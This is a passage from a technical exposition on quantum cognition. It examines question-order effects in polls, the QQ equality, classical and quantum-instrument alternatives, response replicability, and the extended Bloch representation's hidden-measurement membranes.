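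This would be a reasonable explanation for one poll, but for some seventy data sets it would require the same coincidence to keep recurring, since nothing in the fitted model ties the two terms together. *Non-commutative structures of brain and cognition* restates the defenders' argument that the equality has held in studies of attitudes, perception and memory, and that the quantum model has no free parameter that could have been adjusted to fit a violation.

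The baseball poll is an exception to the equality. Just before asking about Rose, interviewers told respondents about his gambling, and just before asking about Jackson, they told them he had been accused of taking money to fix games. Wang and Busemeyer argue that the equality applies only if nothing but answering the first question changes the respondent's state before the second. In this poll, the new information changed it too. The poll is not among the 72 data sets.

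Aerts and Sassoli de Bianchi find this surprising, since the pollster could make the information part of the question, and the equality should then apply to the longer question. But a question that also informs people changes their state before it draws out an answer, and the proof of the QQ equality covers only the second step. Aerts, Sassoli de Bianchi and colleagues make a similar distinction in *Quantum cognition goes beyond-quantum* (2018), where they treat background information as a predictable change of state that comes before the choice.

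The exemption is fair in principle, but it weakens the claim that a failed prediction could not be explained away. Almost every question carries some information, so researchers would have to decide which polls are exempt before they see the results. Repeating the Rose and Jackson questions without the introductions would show whether the information caused the failure.

The band model can also explain the QQ equality without relying on coincidence. Suppose that one respondent's two bands have the same breaking distribution, which is symmetric about the centre but need not be uniform. Then a particle at cos θ after a "yes" has the same chance of switching as a particle at −cos θ after a "no", and this chance is the same in both question orders. This respondent therefore satisfies the QQ equality exactly. So does any group of such respondents, because a group's q is the average of its members'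 values.

Aerts and Sassoli de Bianchi give an example with two respondents whose bands are centred, one with ε = 1 and the other with ε = 0.4. Fitting their pooled frequencies as if they came from one person requires unequal, off-centre bands, yet one "yes" and one "no" still make up 23.75% of the pooled results in both orders. They acknowledge that the off-centre bands of the Clinton/Gore fit may also result from pooling. On this account, q is near zero because each person treats the two questions alike and doesn't favour "yes" or "no". This assumption about people doesn't require the Born rule, and future polls could contradict it.

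### Classical routes to the same equality

Wang and colleagues had challenged others to explain the equality with a classical probability model. Kellen, Singmann and Batchelder responded in *Classic-Probability Accounts Of Mirrored (Quantum-Like) Order Effects In Human Judgments* with a class of "repeat-choice" models, in which some people repeat their first answer when asked the second question, instead of answering it afresh.

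An invented example shows why this works. Suppose everyone privately has a fixed answer to each question, and a third of respondents, whatever their views, repeat their first answer when asked the second question. Then the only people who give two different answers are those in the other two-thirds whose private answers differ. Their share is the same in both orders, so q is exactly zero. There is still an order effect, because the repeaters copy their answer about Clinton in one half of the poll and their answer about Gore in the other.

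Suppose 48% of people privately answer "yes" to both questions, 28% only to Gore, 5% only to Clinton, and 19% to neither. When Gore comes first, the share who say "yes" to both is two-thirds of 48% plus a third of the 76% who say "yes" to Gore, or 57.3%. When Clinton comes first, it is 49.7%. All eight of the model's frequencies are within 1.3 points of the poll's, which is compatible with sampling error. The model has four free parameters, fewer than the two-band fit.

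This version also predicts that each kind of unlike answer will be equally common in both orders, whereas the QQ equality requires only that their sum stay the same. In the poll, "yes" to Clinton with "no" to Gore went from 4.5% to 2.6%, and "no" to Clinton with "yes" to Gore went from 17.7% to 19.9%. Neither change is statistically significant with these sample sizes. Larger surveys could show whether such shifts are real. If they are, plain repetition cannot fully explain the results.

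Fintan Costello and Paul Watts offer a different classical account, which *Order Effects in Bayesian Updates* (2021) summarises as classical probability theory with some noise. In their model, people estimate probabilities correctly in principle, but make random errors when they recall relevant examples. These errors systematically bias individual estimates, but the biases cancel in certain combinations of estimates, including the one in the QQ equality. The equality therefore supports quantum models only against rivals that cannot produce it, such as the Bayesian and Markov models that Wang and Busemeyer examined.

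### Counting parameters

The Clinton/Gore poll has eight frequencies, but each column of the table adds to 100%, which leaves six independent numbers. The two-band model has seven parameters: two for each band, one for the angle between the bands and two for the particle's starting point. Its exact fit is therefore not evidence that the model is right. With a free choice of scale, the model would have failed only if a "yes" to Clinton had been associated with a "yes" to Gore in one order and with a "no" in the other.

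The split into settled and undecided people also uses seven parameters, so its close match to the eight frequencies is no more impressive than the two-band model's. But no choice of its parameters could produce a q of 0.15, whereas the two-band model fits the baseball poll as easily as the political one. The Hilbert-space model made a testable prediction, the QQ equality, that the two-band model, as published, did not make.

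A third question would put the two-band model to a comparable test. Suppose a pollster adds a question C, about another politician, and puts each of the six ordered pairs to a separate group of people. Each pair supplies three independent frequencies, for a total of 18. If people's first answers don't depend on a question they haven't heard yet, three of these are duplicates, and 15 remain. The model needs 11 parameters: six for the three bands, three for the angles between them and two for the starting point. To fit the model, the data must therefore satisfy four equations, whatever the parameter values.

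These equations have not been published, but they follow directly from the formula for the ε-model. For Gore's band, the chance of "yes" after a "yes" to Clinton and the chance after a "no" to Clinton add up to 1 − d_B/ε_B. In the poll, the sum is 0.916 + 0.380 = 1.296. The same band has to produce the same sum after the third question:

P(B yes | A yes) + P(B yes | A no) = P(B yes | C yes) + P(B yes | C no)

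The bands for A and C each give an equation of the same form. If the bands were uniform, each of these sums would equal 1, the constraint that the gamble violated.

The fourth equation concerns the strength of the influence between questions. Let D(B|A) be P(B yes | A yes) − P(B yes | A no), which equals cos θ/ε_B in the model. Going around the three questions in either direction must give the same product:

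D(B|A) × D(C|B) × D(A|C) = D(A|B) × D(B|C) × D(C|A)

Each side contains the same three cosines, divided by the same three values of ε. The third question also fixes the value of ε_A, because with three bands that point in different directions, the particle is on the surface of the sphere at only one scale.

With 500 people per pair, such a poll would need 3,000 respondents, about as many as the largest survey in Wang and colleagues' collection. If the four equations held, that would be a real success for the model. If they failed, one sphere with one set of evenly breaking stretches could not describe the pooled answers, though a model that mixes respondents with different bands still might.

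## Giving the same answer again after another question

A pollster could also ask about Clinton, then Gore, then Clinton again. The two-band fit of the Clinton/Gore poll predicts that 33% of all respondents would reverse their answer about Clinton, although most people would expect them to repeat it. After a "yes" to both questions, the particle is at Gore's "yes" end, and from there it goes to "yes" on Clinton's band only 73.9% of the time. After a "yes" to Clinton and a "no" to Gore, it does so only 10.7% of the time.

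Researchers use the term "response replicability" for the expected consistency between a person's answers to the same question. In *Quantum Cognition Beyond Hilbert Space I*, Aerts, Beltran and colleagues (2016) distinguish "adjacent" replicability, where the pollster asks question A twice in a row, from "separated" replicability, where the pollster asks question B in between. The sphere model has adjacent replicability with any band, so the difficulty is in achieving the separated form.

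### Why order effects rule it out in standard quantum models

With uniform bands on one sphere, the conflict is easy to see. Let u be the probability that the answers to A and B differ, which is (1 − cos θ)/2 whatever the first answer was. The respondent returns to the first answer either by agreeing at both steps or by switching at both, so

P(same answer to A) = (1 − u)² + u²

This equals 1 only if u is 0 or 1. The two bands then lie along the same line, so B is either the same question as A or its opposite, and the order of the questions makes no difference.

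Khrennikov, Basieva, Dzhafarov and Busemeyer proved in *Quantum Models for Psychological Measurements* (2014) that larger Hilbert spaces have the same problem. Let P be the projection onto one answer to A, Q the projection onto one answer to B, and ψ the state before the first question.

1. After these two answers, the state points along QPψ.
2. The same answer to A is now certain only if projecting onto it again changes nothing, so PQPψ = QPψ.
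3. People do not all start in exactly the same state, so this must also hold for every state close to ψ. That is possible only if PQP = QP.
4. Reversing the order of the factors on both sides gives PQP = PQ. Therefore PQ = QP, which means that the projections commute.
5. The probability of the two answers is ⟨ψ, PQPψ⟩ when A comes first and ⟨ψ, QPQψ⟩ when B comes first. If P and Q commute, both are equal to ⟨ψ, PQψ⟩, and there is no order effect.

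Opinions might also drift between questions, and the proof allows for this. But the drift cannot affect the probabilities if people always repeat their answer when asked the same question twice in a row, with any of a range of short delays in between.

*Incorporating episodic memory into quantum models of judgment and decision* (Busemeyer, Ozawa and colleagues, 2025) reports a later analysis that reaches the same conclusion for a single starting state, without the third step. Jordan's result makes this plausible. It splits respondents into people with settled answers and people represented on spheres with uniform bands. People with settled answers always repeat them, so any order effect must come from the people on the spheres. But unless their two bands lie along the same line, some of these people also reverse their answers.

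The proof rules out only perfect repetition, and the number of reversals can be small. In the earlier illustration, 65% of the Clinton/Gore respondents had settled views, and the other 35% were undecided and represented by a sphere whose "yes" ends were 60 degrees apart. That angle gives u = 0.25, so 37.5% of the undecided people, or 13% of all respondents, would reverse their answer about Clinton.

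Another split, also invented, gives far fewer reversals. Suppose half the respondents have settled views: 28.4% of all respondents think both men are honest, 17.9% only Gore, 3.0% only Clinton and 0.7% neither. The sphere model describes the other half, with the two "yes" ends only 18 degrees apart and the particle starting at about −0.16 on Clinton's band and 0.16 on Gore's. All eight frequencies are then within 1.3 points of the poll's, but u is only 0.024, so 2.4% of all respondents would reverse. A weakness of this split is that almost nobody has a settled distrust of both men. Even so, a poll in which 97% of people repeated their answer would not be enough to reject the Hilbert-space model.

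### Answers that change the band

Aerts and Sassoli de Bianchi get perfect repetition by letting answers change the bands as well as the particle's position. Suppose someone has said "yes" to A and then "yes" to B. The particle is at B's "yes" end, so it will land on A's band at cos θ, and it could go to "no" only if the band broke above that point. The rule makes this upper part unbreakable and rescales the density of the rest so that it again adds up to 1. If F(cos θ) is the original probability of a break below cos θ, the new density is

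ρ(x)/F(cos θ) for x below cos θ, and 0 above it

The probability of "yes" is now F(cos θ)/F(cos θ) = 1.

In the Clinton/Gore fit, Clinton's band can originally break anywhere between −0.42 and 0.58. If someone says "yes" to Clinton and then "yes" to Gore, the particle lands at 0.32. The rule then lets Clinton's band break only between −0.42 and 0.32 and raises the density there by a factor of 1.35. If the answer about Gore is "no", the particle lands at −0.32, so the band can break only between −0.42 and −0.32, where the density rises about ninefold. If the person first said "no" to Clinton, the rule instead makes the part of the band below the particle unbreakable. If the pollster then returns to Gore, Gore's band changes in the same way. From then on, the particle moves back and forth between the two answers without any randomness.

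Aerts and Sassoli de Bianchi also give a simpler rule for people who never change an answer. After a "yes" to A, A's band can break only at its "no" end, and after a "no" only at its "yes" end. The particle's position then no longer affects the answer, and the respondent in effect repeats a stored answer.

Both rules put memory into the measurement. Aerts and Sassoli de Bianchi argue that a state such as "Gore is honest and Clinton is honest" contains more than a point on the sphere can represent. They therefore keep only the latest answer in the particle's position and store the earlier one in the band. They compare the earlier answer to one that a person is no longer conscious of but that still influences them from memory.

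Neither rule changes a band until the respondent has answered that band's question. The rules therefore don't affect the fits to two-question polls, and such polls cannot test them. Both rules also work with uniform bands, so replicability gives no reason to prefer the off-centre bands of the Clinton/Gore fit. A sphere with uniform bands and either rule would produce order effects, satisfy the QQ equality and guarantee that people repeat their answers.

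### What the rule predicts beyond repetition

Aerts and Sassoli de Bianchi chose the first rule to produce replicability, so replicability is not evidence for it. But the rule leaves part of the band breakable, and a later question can make the answer uncertain again. In their example, someone has said "yes" to both Clinton and Gore. The pollster then says that newspapers report a new scandal about Clinton and asks whether this reduces the person's trust in him (question C). A "yes" to C may move the particle to a position from which it lands on the breakable part of Clinton's band, below the point where it landed after the "yes" to Gore. The person may then give either answer when asked again about Clinton's honesty.

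Suppose the particle lands at 0 after this "yes" to C. On Clinton's original band, the probability of "yes" from there would be 42%. On the shortened band it is 57%, so the earlier "yes" still has some influence. In general, the rule implies

P(A yes again | A yes, B yes, C yes) = P(A yes | C yes)/P(A yes | B yes)

If the ratio is more than 1, the repeated "yes" is certain. The two probabilities on the right are for people who have not answered A before, so a pollster could measure them in separate groups. This equation has not been published, but it follows from the rescaled density, and checking it would test the rule.

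The example also exposes a gap in the rule. A's band changes after the answer to B but not after a "yes" to C. If the pollster left out B, C would come between the two askings of A, and the rule would make people certain to repeat their first answer. News of a scandal could then shake people's trust in Clinton only if they had first answered a question about Gore. To avoid this, Aerts and Sassoli de Bianchi would have to specify in advance which questions, and which answers to them, guarantee that an earlier answer will be repeated, since without such a principle the model can accommodate any result.

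*The GTR-model* (Aerts and Sassoli de Bianchi, 2015) replies to the general charge that its bands have too many free parameters. It points out that Einstein's theory of gravity also allows any distribution of matter and energy, and that nobody counts this against the theory, because it relates the distribution to other quantities in a fixed way. But astronomers can estimate the matter in a region independently and check the gravity the equations predict from it, whereas nobody has measured a respondent's breaking density independently of the answers it should explain.

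### Generalised measurements and quantum instruments

Other researchers have looked for a solution within quantum theory. A positive operator-valued measure (POVM) is a generalised measurement that allows for noise. It replaces the projection with an operator E, and the probability of "yes" is ⟨ψ, Eψ⟩. This probability might be 0.9 at one point of the sphere and 0.2 at the opposite point. Khrennikov and Basieva (2018), in *Quantum model for psychological measurements*, recommend POVMs for data in which two such probabilities do not add up to 1, as in the two-stage gamble.

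In this example no state makes "yes" certain, so someone who has just said "yes" might say "no" a moment later. *Quantum Models for Psychological Measurements* proves that if people always give the same answer when immediately asked again, the POVM must be an ordinary projection, which brings back the conflict with order effects. Mathematically, any POVM is equivalent to a projection in a larger space that includes an environment, but Khrennikov and Basieva concede that the psychological meaning of this environment is unclear.

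A quantum instrument specifies a probability and a new state for each answer. It is more flexible than a projective measurement because the new state does not have to come from a projection. *Application of Theory of Quantum Instruments to Psychology* (Ozawa and Khrennikov, 2019) uses instruments to combine order effects with replicability. In its example, a person can hold any of four pairs of opinions on A and B. Asking A reveals the person's opinion on A and makes their opinion on B the opposite of it. Asking B does the same with A and B swapped.

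Someone who starts with "no" on both questions therefore says "no" to A and "yes" to B if A comes first, but "no" to B and "yes" to A if B comes first. Once the two opinions differ, further questions don't change them, so the person repeats both answers every time. The example proves that answers can depend on the order of the questions and still be repeated, but it does not describe a real poll, since everyone gives one "yes" and one "no".

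According to *Open Systems, Quantum Probability, and Logic for Quantum-like Modeling*, Ozawa and Khrennikov later proved that instruments can satisfy the QQ equality as well. Busemeyer and colleagues describe the resulting model, which has three types of people. The first type keeps both opinions whatever the pollster asks. The second adjusts the opinion on the second question to contrast with the first answer, and the third adjusts it to agree. The people who give different answers to the two questions are everyone of the second type and those of the first type whose opinions differ. Their combined share is the same whichever question comes first, as the QQ equality requires.

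Ozawa and Khrennikov conclude that order effects come from the way answering changes a person's state, and do not require projections that fail to commute. Their instrument model supports this, but it also makes the quantum formalism seem unnecessary. In the model, everyone starts with a definite opinion on both questions, and each question replaces that pair of opinions with another definite pair. People of the agreeing type behave like the repeaters in the classical repeat-choice model. If a third of people are of this type and the rest never change their opinions, the instrument model gives the same frequencies as the earlier repeat-choice example. With all three types of people, it has 11 free parameters, while a two-question poll has only six independent numbers.

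### Adding a memory for earlier answers

After Ozawa and Khrennikov, Busemeyer proposed a model that keeps the standard projections for opinions and adds a memory register, a separate part of the state that records each answer. When a question comes up again, some people consult their opinion afresh, and others copy the recorded answer. The first answers to A and B are the same as in the standard quantum model, so the order effects and the QQ equality remain. If half of all respondents copied their answers, whatever their views, the reversal rate in the first split would fall from 13% to 6.5%.

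With the memory register, a person can also remember saying "yes" while now having doubts. This cannot happen in the three-type instrument model, where a person's current opinion always matches the answer they gave. The memory register requires an extra parameter, the share of people who copy. Busemeyer and colleagues justify this parameter by pointing out that experimenters do not fully control what participants think about. Someone who hears "Is Clinton honest?" again may instead answer the question "What did I say last time?"

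In 2025, Busemeyer and colleagues added a third model, in which everyone repeats a remembered answer and consults their opinion only if they have no answer in memory. For questions A and B, this model gives the same answers as a sphere with uniform bands and the simpler band rule. The two models differ when a new question follows, because repeating the answer to A moves the particle back to A's end in the band model but leaves the underlying opinion where B put it in the memory model.

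In the invented poll, the "yes" ends for capitalism, soft drugs and nuclear energy are at 0, 60 and 120 degrees. In both models, 75% of people who said "yes" to capitalism and then to soft drugs would say "yes" to nuclear energy. If the pollster repeated the capitalism question before asking about nuclear energy, that share would fall to 25% in the band model but stay at 75% in the memory model.

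### Do people repeat their answers?

The 2014 paper treated replicability as almost certain for a large class of questions, but its authors knew of no systematic study. *Quantum-like cognition and decision making in the light of quantum measurement theory* calls replicability in decision making "heuristically evident". An obvious exception is someone who wants a chocolate bar but may no longer want it after a question about losing weight. The Brussels group itself gives another example, of a child who was not hungry until an adult mentioned chocolate.

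People do not reliably repeat their answers in every kind of judgment. *Quantum Models for Psychological Measurements* cites a 1962 experiment by Atkinson, Carterette and Kinchla in which 24 observers judged which of two fields of light was brighter. When the fields were equally bright twice in a row, observers repeated a "left" answer 53% of the time and a "right" answer 60% of the time. Observers can't recognise such a stimulus as the one they have just judged, whereas poll respondents easily recognise a question about Clinton. This suggests that memory is a major reason people repeat their answers in polls.

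Busemeyer and Wang (2017), in *Is there a problem with quantum models of psychological measurements?*, ran what they describe as the first direct test with opinions. They recruited 325 people online and used 12 pairs of issues that had shown order effects in earlier research, such as approval of President Obama and satisfaction with the state of the country. Participants rated A, then B, then A again from 0 to 100. To discourage them from recalling their first rating, Busemeyer and Wang gave them three-digit numbers to memorise and asked what they thought "AT THIS MOMENT".

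Many ratings of A changed between the first and second time. Busemeyer and Wang calculated the standard deviation of each participant's changes across the 12 issues. It averaged about 10 points, with a quarter of participants below 3.5 and another quarter above 15. As the researchers' quantum model had predicted, the two ratings of A were more closely related on issues where the ratings of A and B were more closely related. The correlation between these two measures across the 12 issues was 0.86.

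These results count against perfect replicability on a fine scale, but they are weak evidence that question B caused the changes. People may not place a slider in exactly the same position twice, even if their opinion hasn't changed. Such noise could also produce the pattern across issues, because noisier ratings of A would correlate less with B and with each other. No group rated A twice without B in between. Busemeyer and Wang decided against including one because the delay would have been shorter and the first rating easier to remember. Participants recalled nearly all the three-digit numbers, so they may well have remembered their ratings too.

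People can also change a rating without switching between "yes" and "no". In Busemeyer and Wang's quantum model, only about 10% of people would cross the middle of the scale, even for the pairs of issues that disturb each other most. In 2025, Busemeyer and colleagues wrote that there was "very scant evidence" that people always repeat a yes-or-no answer even when the question is asked again immediately.

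A more direct test would use yes-or-no questions and two groups. One group would answer A, B and A again, while the other would answer an unrelated question of the same length in place of B. Slips and memory should affect both groups about equally, so any extra reversals in the first group would be due to B. For the Clinton/Gore questions, the band rules and the three-type instrument model predict no extra reversals, while the two splits of the Hilbert-space model predict 13% and 2.4%. A test with a few hundred people per group could detect the 13%, but detecting the 2.4% would probably require a thousand or more per group.

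## More than two answers: from a band to a membrane

Opinion polls often offer a third answer, such as "don't know", but a band can represent only two, one at each end. In the extended Bloch representation, Aerts and Sassoli de Bianchi replace the band with an elastic membrane that has one corner for each answer. The membrane is a simplex: a line segment for two answers, a triangle for three, and a tetrahedron for four. As before, the particle falls onto the elastic, which breaks at an unpredictable point and pulls the particle to one of the answers.

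### Eight dimensions for three answers

A flat triangle would be enough for a single question with three answers. The model needs more dimensions because the same state must also determine the probabilities for every other three-answer question.

In quantum theory, the most general state is a density matrix, a table with N rows and N columns for a system with N outcomes. For a given question, the numbers on the diagonal are the probabilities of the N answers. They add up to 1, so N − 1 of them are free. The numbers off the diagonal affect the answers to other questions. They are complex, but each number below the diagonal mirrors one above it, which leaves N(N − 1)/2 complex numbers, or N(N − 1) real ones. The total is

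(N − 1) + N(N − 1) = N² − 1

Two answers therefore require three dimensions, three answers require eight, and four require fifteen. The states lie in a ball of radius 1, with pure states (the arrows of length one) on the surface and mixed states inside. If **r** is the position of the particle and **n**ᵢ is the corner for answer i, the Born rule becomes

P(i) = (1 + (N − 1) **r**·**n**ᵢ)/N

For N = 2 and a particle on the surface, this is the familiar (1 + cos θ)/2. For N = 3 it is (1 + 2 cos θ)/3. A particle at one corner must have no chance of reaching another, so cos θ between any two corners must be −1/2. The corners are therefore 120 degrees apart and form an equilateral triangle.

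The formula also shows why only part of the eight-dimensional ball can hold states. At the point directly opposite a corner, it gives that corner's answer an impossible probability of (1 − 2)/3 = −1/3. This point lies halfway along the surface between the other two corners. The states form a convex region, so every point on a straight line between two states is also a state. This region includes everything within a distance of 1/(N − 1) from the centre, which is 1/2 for three answers. For two answers the distance is 1, so the whole ball holds states.

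### How the membrane produces an answer

With three answers, asking the question sets off these steps:

1. The particle falls perpendicularly onto the triangle and sticks.
2. Straight lines from the particle to the corners divide the triangle into three regions, each opposite one corner and touching the other two.
3. The membrane breaks at an unpredictable point λ.
4. The whole region around λ disintegrates, and the membrane comes loose from the two corners that this region touches.
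5. The membrane contracts towards the remaining corner and takes the particle along. That corner is the answer and the new state.

Each point on the membrane is a weighted average of the corners, with weights that add up to 1. The particle's weights after the fall equal the Born probabilities. If a point has weight wᵢ on corner i, its dot product with **n**ᵢ is (N wᵢ − 1)/(N − 1), because the dot product of **n**ᵢ with itself is 1 and with every other corner is −1/(N − 1). Inserting this into the formula above gives P(i) = wᵢ. The fall does not change these probabilities because it is perpendicular to the membrane.

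We can easily imagine building the machine with the band, but a real rubber sheet would not tear neatly along the lines between the regions. Aerts and Sassoli de Bianchi assume that these boundaries resist tearing and stress that the membrane is an abstract object. With three or more answers, each breaking point still leads to one definite answer, but we can no longer explain why using familiar mechanics.

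### Regions as pyramids

The probability that a uniform membrane breaks in a given region is that region's share of the total area or volume. *The infinite-dimensional extended Bloch representation* (Sassoli de Bianchi, 2026) gives a short proof that these shares equal the Born probabilities. The proof uses the fact that a pyramid's volume is its base times its height, divided by the number of dimensions.

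Take the side of the membrane opposite corner i as the base. The whole membrane is a pyramid on this base with its tip at corner i, and the region that leads to answer i is a pyramid on the same base with its tip at the particle. Their volumes are therefore in the same proportion as their heights. Corner i is at height h = N/(N − 1), and the other corners are at height 0, so a particle with weight pᵢ on corner i is at height h pᵢ. Hence

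volume of region i / volume of membrane = h pᵢ / h = pᵢ

In Sassoli de Bianchi's example, the probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The triangle has sides of length 1.732, a height of 1.5 and an area of 1.299. The particle is 0.75, 0.45 and 0.30 from the three sides, so the regions have areas of 0.650, 0.390 and 0.260, which are 50%, 30% and 20% of the total.

As with the band, the proof takes the quantum geometry of the ball for granted.

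Pollsters could test this geometry by asking two questions in both orders, with three answer boxes for each question. Each order gives nine frequencies that add up to 100%, so the two orders give 16 independent numbers. With uniform membranes, one corner per box and a pure starting state, the model has eight parameters, four for the position of the two membranes relative to each other and four for the starting state. That leaves eight conditions the data must meet, which come from the quantum law of reciprocity. This count has not been published, but it follows from the formula for P(i). The Clinton/Gore poll violated reciprocity by so much that adding a third box alone is unlikely to make the one-corner model fit.

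### A race between clocks

The answer can also be found without drawing any regions. Sassoli de Bianchi shows that it is the i with the smallest ratio λᵢ/pᵢ, where λ₁ to λ_N are the weights of the breaking point. A break in region i lies on a straight line between the particle and some point on the side opposite corner i. The break's position is therefore t parts the particle's position and 1 − t parts that other point, which has no weight on corner i. This makes λᵢ equal to t pᵢ, while every other λⱼ is t pⱼ plus a non-negative amount. So the ratio for i is t, and no other ratio is smaller. In the example, a break at (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) gives ratios of 0.4, 0.67 and 3, so the result is answer 1.

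To choose a breaking point uniformly, one can draw N independent numbers Eᵢ from an exponential distribution with mean 1 and divide each by their sum. Dividing by the same sum doesn't change which ratio is smallest, so the answer is the i with the smallest Eᵢ/pᵢ. Sassoli de Bianchi pictures N fuses lit at the same moment. Fuse i has length Eᵢ, set by the hidden measurement, and burns at speed pᵢ, set by the state. The first fuse to burn out determines the answer.

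The time Eᵢ/pᵢ behaves like the ringing time of a clock with rate pᵢ: the probability that the clock has not rung by time t is e^(−pᵢt). For clock i to ring first at time t, it must ring then and all the others must still be silent. The others' rates add up to 1 − pᵢ, so

P(i rings first) = ∫ pᵢ e^(−pᵢt) e^(−(1−pᵢ)t) dt = ∫ pᵢ e^(−t) dt = pᵢ

with both integrals taken from 0 to infinity.

Psychologists also model choices as races, in which each option gathers support over time and the first to finish becomes the response. Sassoli de Bianchi leaves the connection with psychology's random-utility models to a later article, but part of it follows directly from the formula. If the clocks have any positive rates vᵢ, the probability that clock i rings first is

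vᵢ/(v₁ + … + v_N)

This is the choice rule the psychologist Duncan Luce proposed in 1959, with vᵢ as the strength of option i. The race is also a random-utility model, in which each option has a fixed value plus random noise and people choose the option with the highest total. The option with the smallest Eᵢ/pᵢ also has the largest log pᵢ − log Eᵢ, where log pᵢ is the fixed value and −log Eᵢ is the noise.

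For one fixed list of options, Luce's rule fits any set of frequencies. It becomes testable when an option is removed, because the remaining options must keep their proportions. Without the third answer, 0.5 and 0.3 would become 0.625 and 0.375. The race makes the same prediction if removing an answer only stops its clock. But in the extended Bloch representation, a question with different boxes is a different measurement with its own membrane, so the proportions may change. This flexibility may be useful because a new political party, for example, probably takes most of its votes from the party it resembles, which Luce's rule does not allow.

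The race is less convincing as a model of decision times. Its rates always add up to 1, so the time until the first ring has the same distribution for every state and every answer. People would then take as long to make an easy choice as a close one. A model of decision times would have to let the total rate vary, which would not change the membrane's answer.

### Answers that combine several outcomes

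Suppose a pollster wants to treat "no" and "don't know" as one answer. If the form has all three boxes and the pollster adds the counts for those two together afterwards, nothing changes on the membrane. The particle still ends at the corner for "no" or the corner for "don't know".

The situation is different if the form offers only "yes" and "anything else", so that the interview never distinguishes "no" from "don't know". Aerts and Sassoli de Bianchi illustrate the difference with a coin that can land on heads, tails or its edge. An observer could count heads and edge as one result and leave the coin where it fell. But if a colleague picks up every coin that landed on heads or its edge and places it on a table with tails facing up, the coin's new state doesn't show which of the two ways it landed.

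For the two-box form, the model removes the boundary between the regions for "no" and "don't know", so a break in either region destroys both. The membrane first detaches from the "yes" corner and pulls the particle to the edge between the other two corners. The weights 0.3 and 0.2 are rescaled proportionally to 0.6 and 0.4. The membrane then detaches from these corners too, and the particle rises perpendicularly to its final position. Aerts and Sassoli de Bianchi show that this position is the state Pψ/‖Pψ‖ given by the standard theory, where P now projects onto a plane instead of a single axis.

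The probability of "anything else" is 0.5 on either form, but the next question can reveal the difference. Suppose the state arrow starts with components √0.5, √0.3 and √0.2. On the two-box form, "anything else" changes them to 0, √0.6 and √0.4. If a later question has an answer whose axis lies halfway between the "no" and "don't know" axes, the probability of that answer is

(√0.6 + √0.4)²/2 = 0.99

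On the three-box form, the particle is at one of the two corners, and each corner gives a probability of only 0.5. The difference is an interference term, like the one that appeared when the pollster left out question A.

The membrane can therefore also represent the Hilbert-space models in which a "yes" or "no" covers several dimensions, including their prediction of the QQ equality.

### Uneven membranes

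In the GTR model, a membrane can break unevenly, as a band can. The probability of answer i is then the integral of the breaking density ρ over region i.

A membrane that breaks only along its sides is the counterpart of the band that breaks only at its ends, and it can represent an ordinary coin toss. Aerts and Sassoli de Bianchi quote a probability of 1 in 6,000 that an American nickel lands on its edge, with the rest split equally between heads and tails. If the membrane breaks along the side opposite the "edge" corner once in 6,000 times, and along the other two sides equally often, it reproduces these probabilities wherever the particle is inside the triangle.

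If ρ is the same for every state, moving the particle straight towards a corner cannot make that corner's answer less likely, because the move enlarges the region that leads there. The same restriction applies to the band.

The GTR model also allows state spaces other than the quantum one. The states may form any suitable convex region, provided all the membranes share a centre and every state can fall perpendicularly onto every membrane. A person who does not understand the language of a question would be outside this region, in what Aerts and Sassoli de Bianchi call a confined state.

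Changing the state space alone would not explain the reciprocity failures in the polls. If the membranes are uniform, the probability of passing from corner **n** of one membrane to corner **m** of another depends only on **n**·**m**, which is the same in both directions.

### Only the uniform membrane gives the Born rule

In November 2026, Sassoli de Bianchi proved that a membrane must be uniform to reproduce the Born rule for all states, giving each answer i with probability pᵢ wherever the particle lands in the interior. The theorem assumes that the breaking density is the same for every state and that the membrane has zero probability of breaking on its outer sides.

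For the band, the Born rule requires the cumulative curve F to be a straight line, so the density must be constant. With more answers, the proof uses the rule of the smallest ratio, which gives answer N when λⱼ/λ_N is greater than pⱼ/p_N for every other answer j. As the particle moves around the membrane, these thresholds take all positive values. The Born probabilities of answer N therefore determine the joint distribution of the ratios λⱼ/λ_N, and the ratios determine the breaking point. So the probabilities of a single answer, taken over all states, are enough to reconstruct the whole membrane.

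The theorem implies that an average over uneven membranes, chosen independently of the state, gives the Born rule only if the average is uniform. It also requires agreement with the Born rule for every state, which a poll with one starting state cannot establish. The theorem does not explain why a membrane would be uniform.

### Infinitely many answers

A measurement of an electron's position has infinitely many possible results. As the number of results grows, the volumes of the membrane and its regions shrink towards zero, and their ratio becomes an undefined 0/0. Aerts and Sassoli de Bianchi (2017), in *The Extended Bloch Representation of Quantum Mechanics for Infinite-Dimensional Entities*, avoided this problem by noting that real detectors distinguish only a finite number of results, each of which combines many states. They speculated that hidden measurements might arise only when the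 number of possible results is finite.

Sassoli de Bianchi has shown that the mechanism does not need this restriction. In a ball of radius 1, the breaking points gather around the centre as N grows. Their mean squared distance from the centre is 1/(N + 1), so with 10,000 answers a typical breaking point is about 0.01 away. He therefore enlarges the ball to a radius of N − 1, which leaves all ratios of volumes unchanged.

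The distances from the breaking point to the sides of the membrane are then Nλᵢ. As N grows, any fixed number of these distances become independent exponential numbers with mean 1, like the fuse lengths in the race. With infinitely many fuses, fuse i still burns out first with probability pᵢ, provided the probabilities add up to 1. If infinitely many fuses all burned at the same speed, none would burn out first, because for every fuse another would burn out sooner.

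The radius has to grow in proportion to N. If it grew more slowly, the distances to the sides would shrink to zero, and if it grew faster, they would increase without limit. Even at the right rate, the breaking points end up infinitely far from the centre and no longer fit into the same space as the states. The particle also recedes to infinity, and only its direction still matters. The membrane becomes a purely mathematical limit, although the race is still easy to picture.

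For a continuous quantity such as position, Sassoli de Bianchi replaces the breaking point with a random rain of points above the line of possible positions, spread evenly on average. A curve with the shape of the Born density p(x) starts flat along the line and grows upwards, and the first point it touches determines the result. Where p(x) is large, the curve rises faster and is more likely to touch a point first. The probability of a result in any interval is the area under p(x) over that interval, in agreement with the Born rule.

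### Other schemes for many answers

The uniqueness theorem holds for a membrane divided into these particular regions. Other hidden measurement schemes produce the same probabilities in different ways. Coecke's model with a random number λ between 0 and 1 works for any number of answers, even infinitely many. If the probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, for example, a λ below 0.5 could give answer 1, a λ between 0.5 and 0.8 answer 2, and a λ above 0.8 answer 3.

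Coecke also represented all the measurements on an N-outcome quantum system together in a real space of N² dimensions. For two outcomes this requires four dimensions rather than the sphere's three, so Aerts and Sassoli de Bianchi do not regard it as the natural extension of the sphere. Sven Aerts stays within the complex Hilbert space and uses a principle of consistent interaction to assign each state of the apparatus to an outcome. He derives the Born rule from this.

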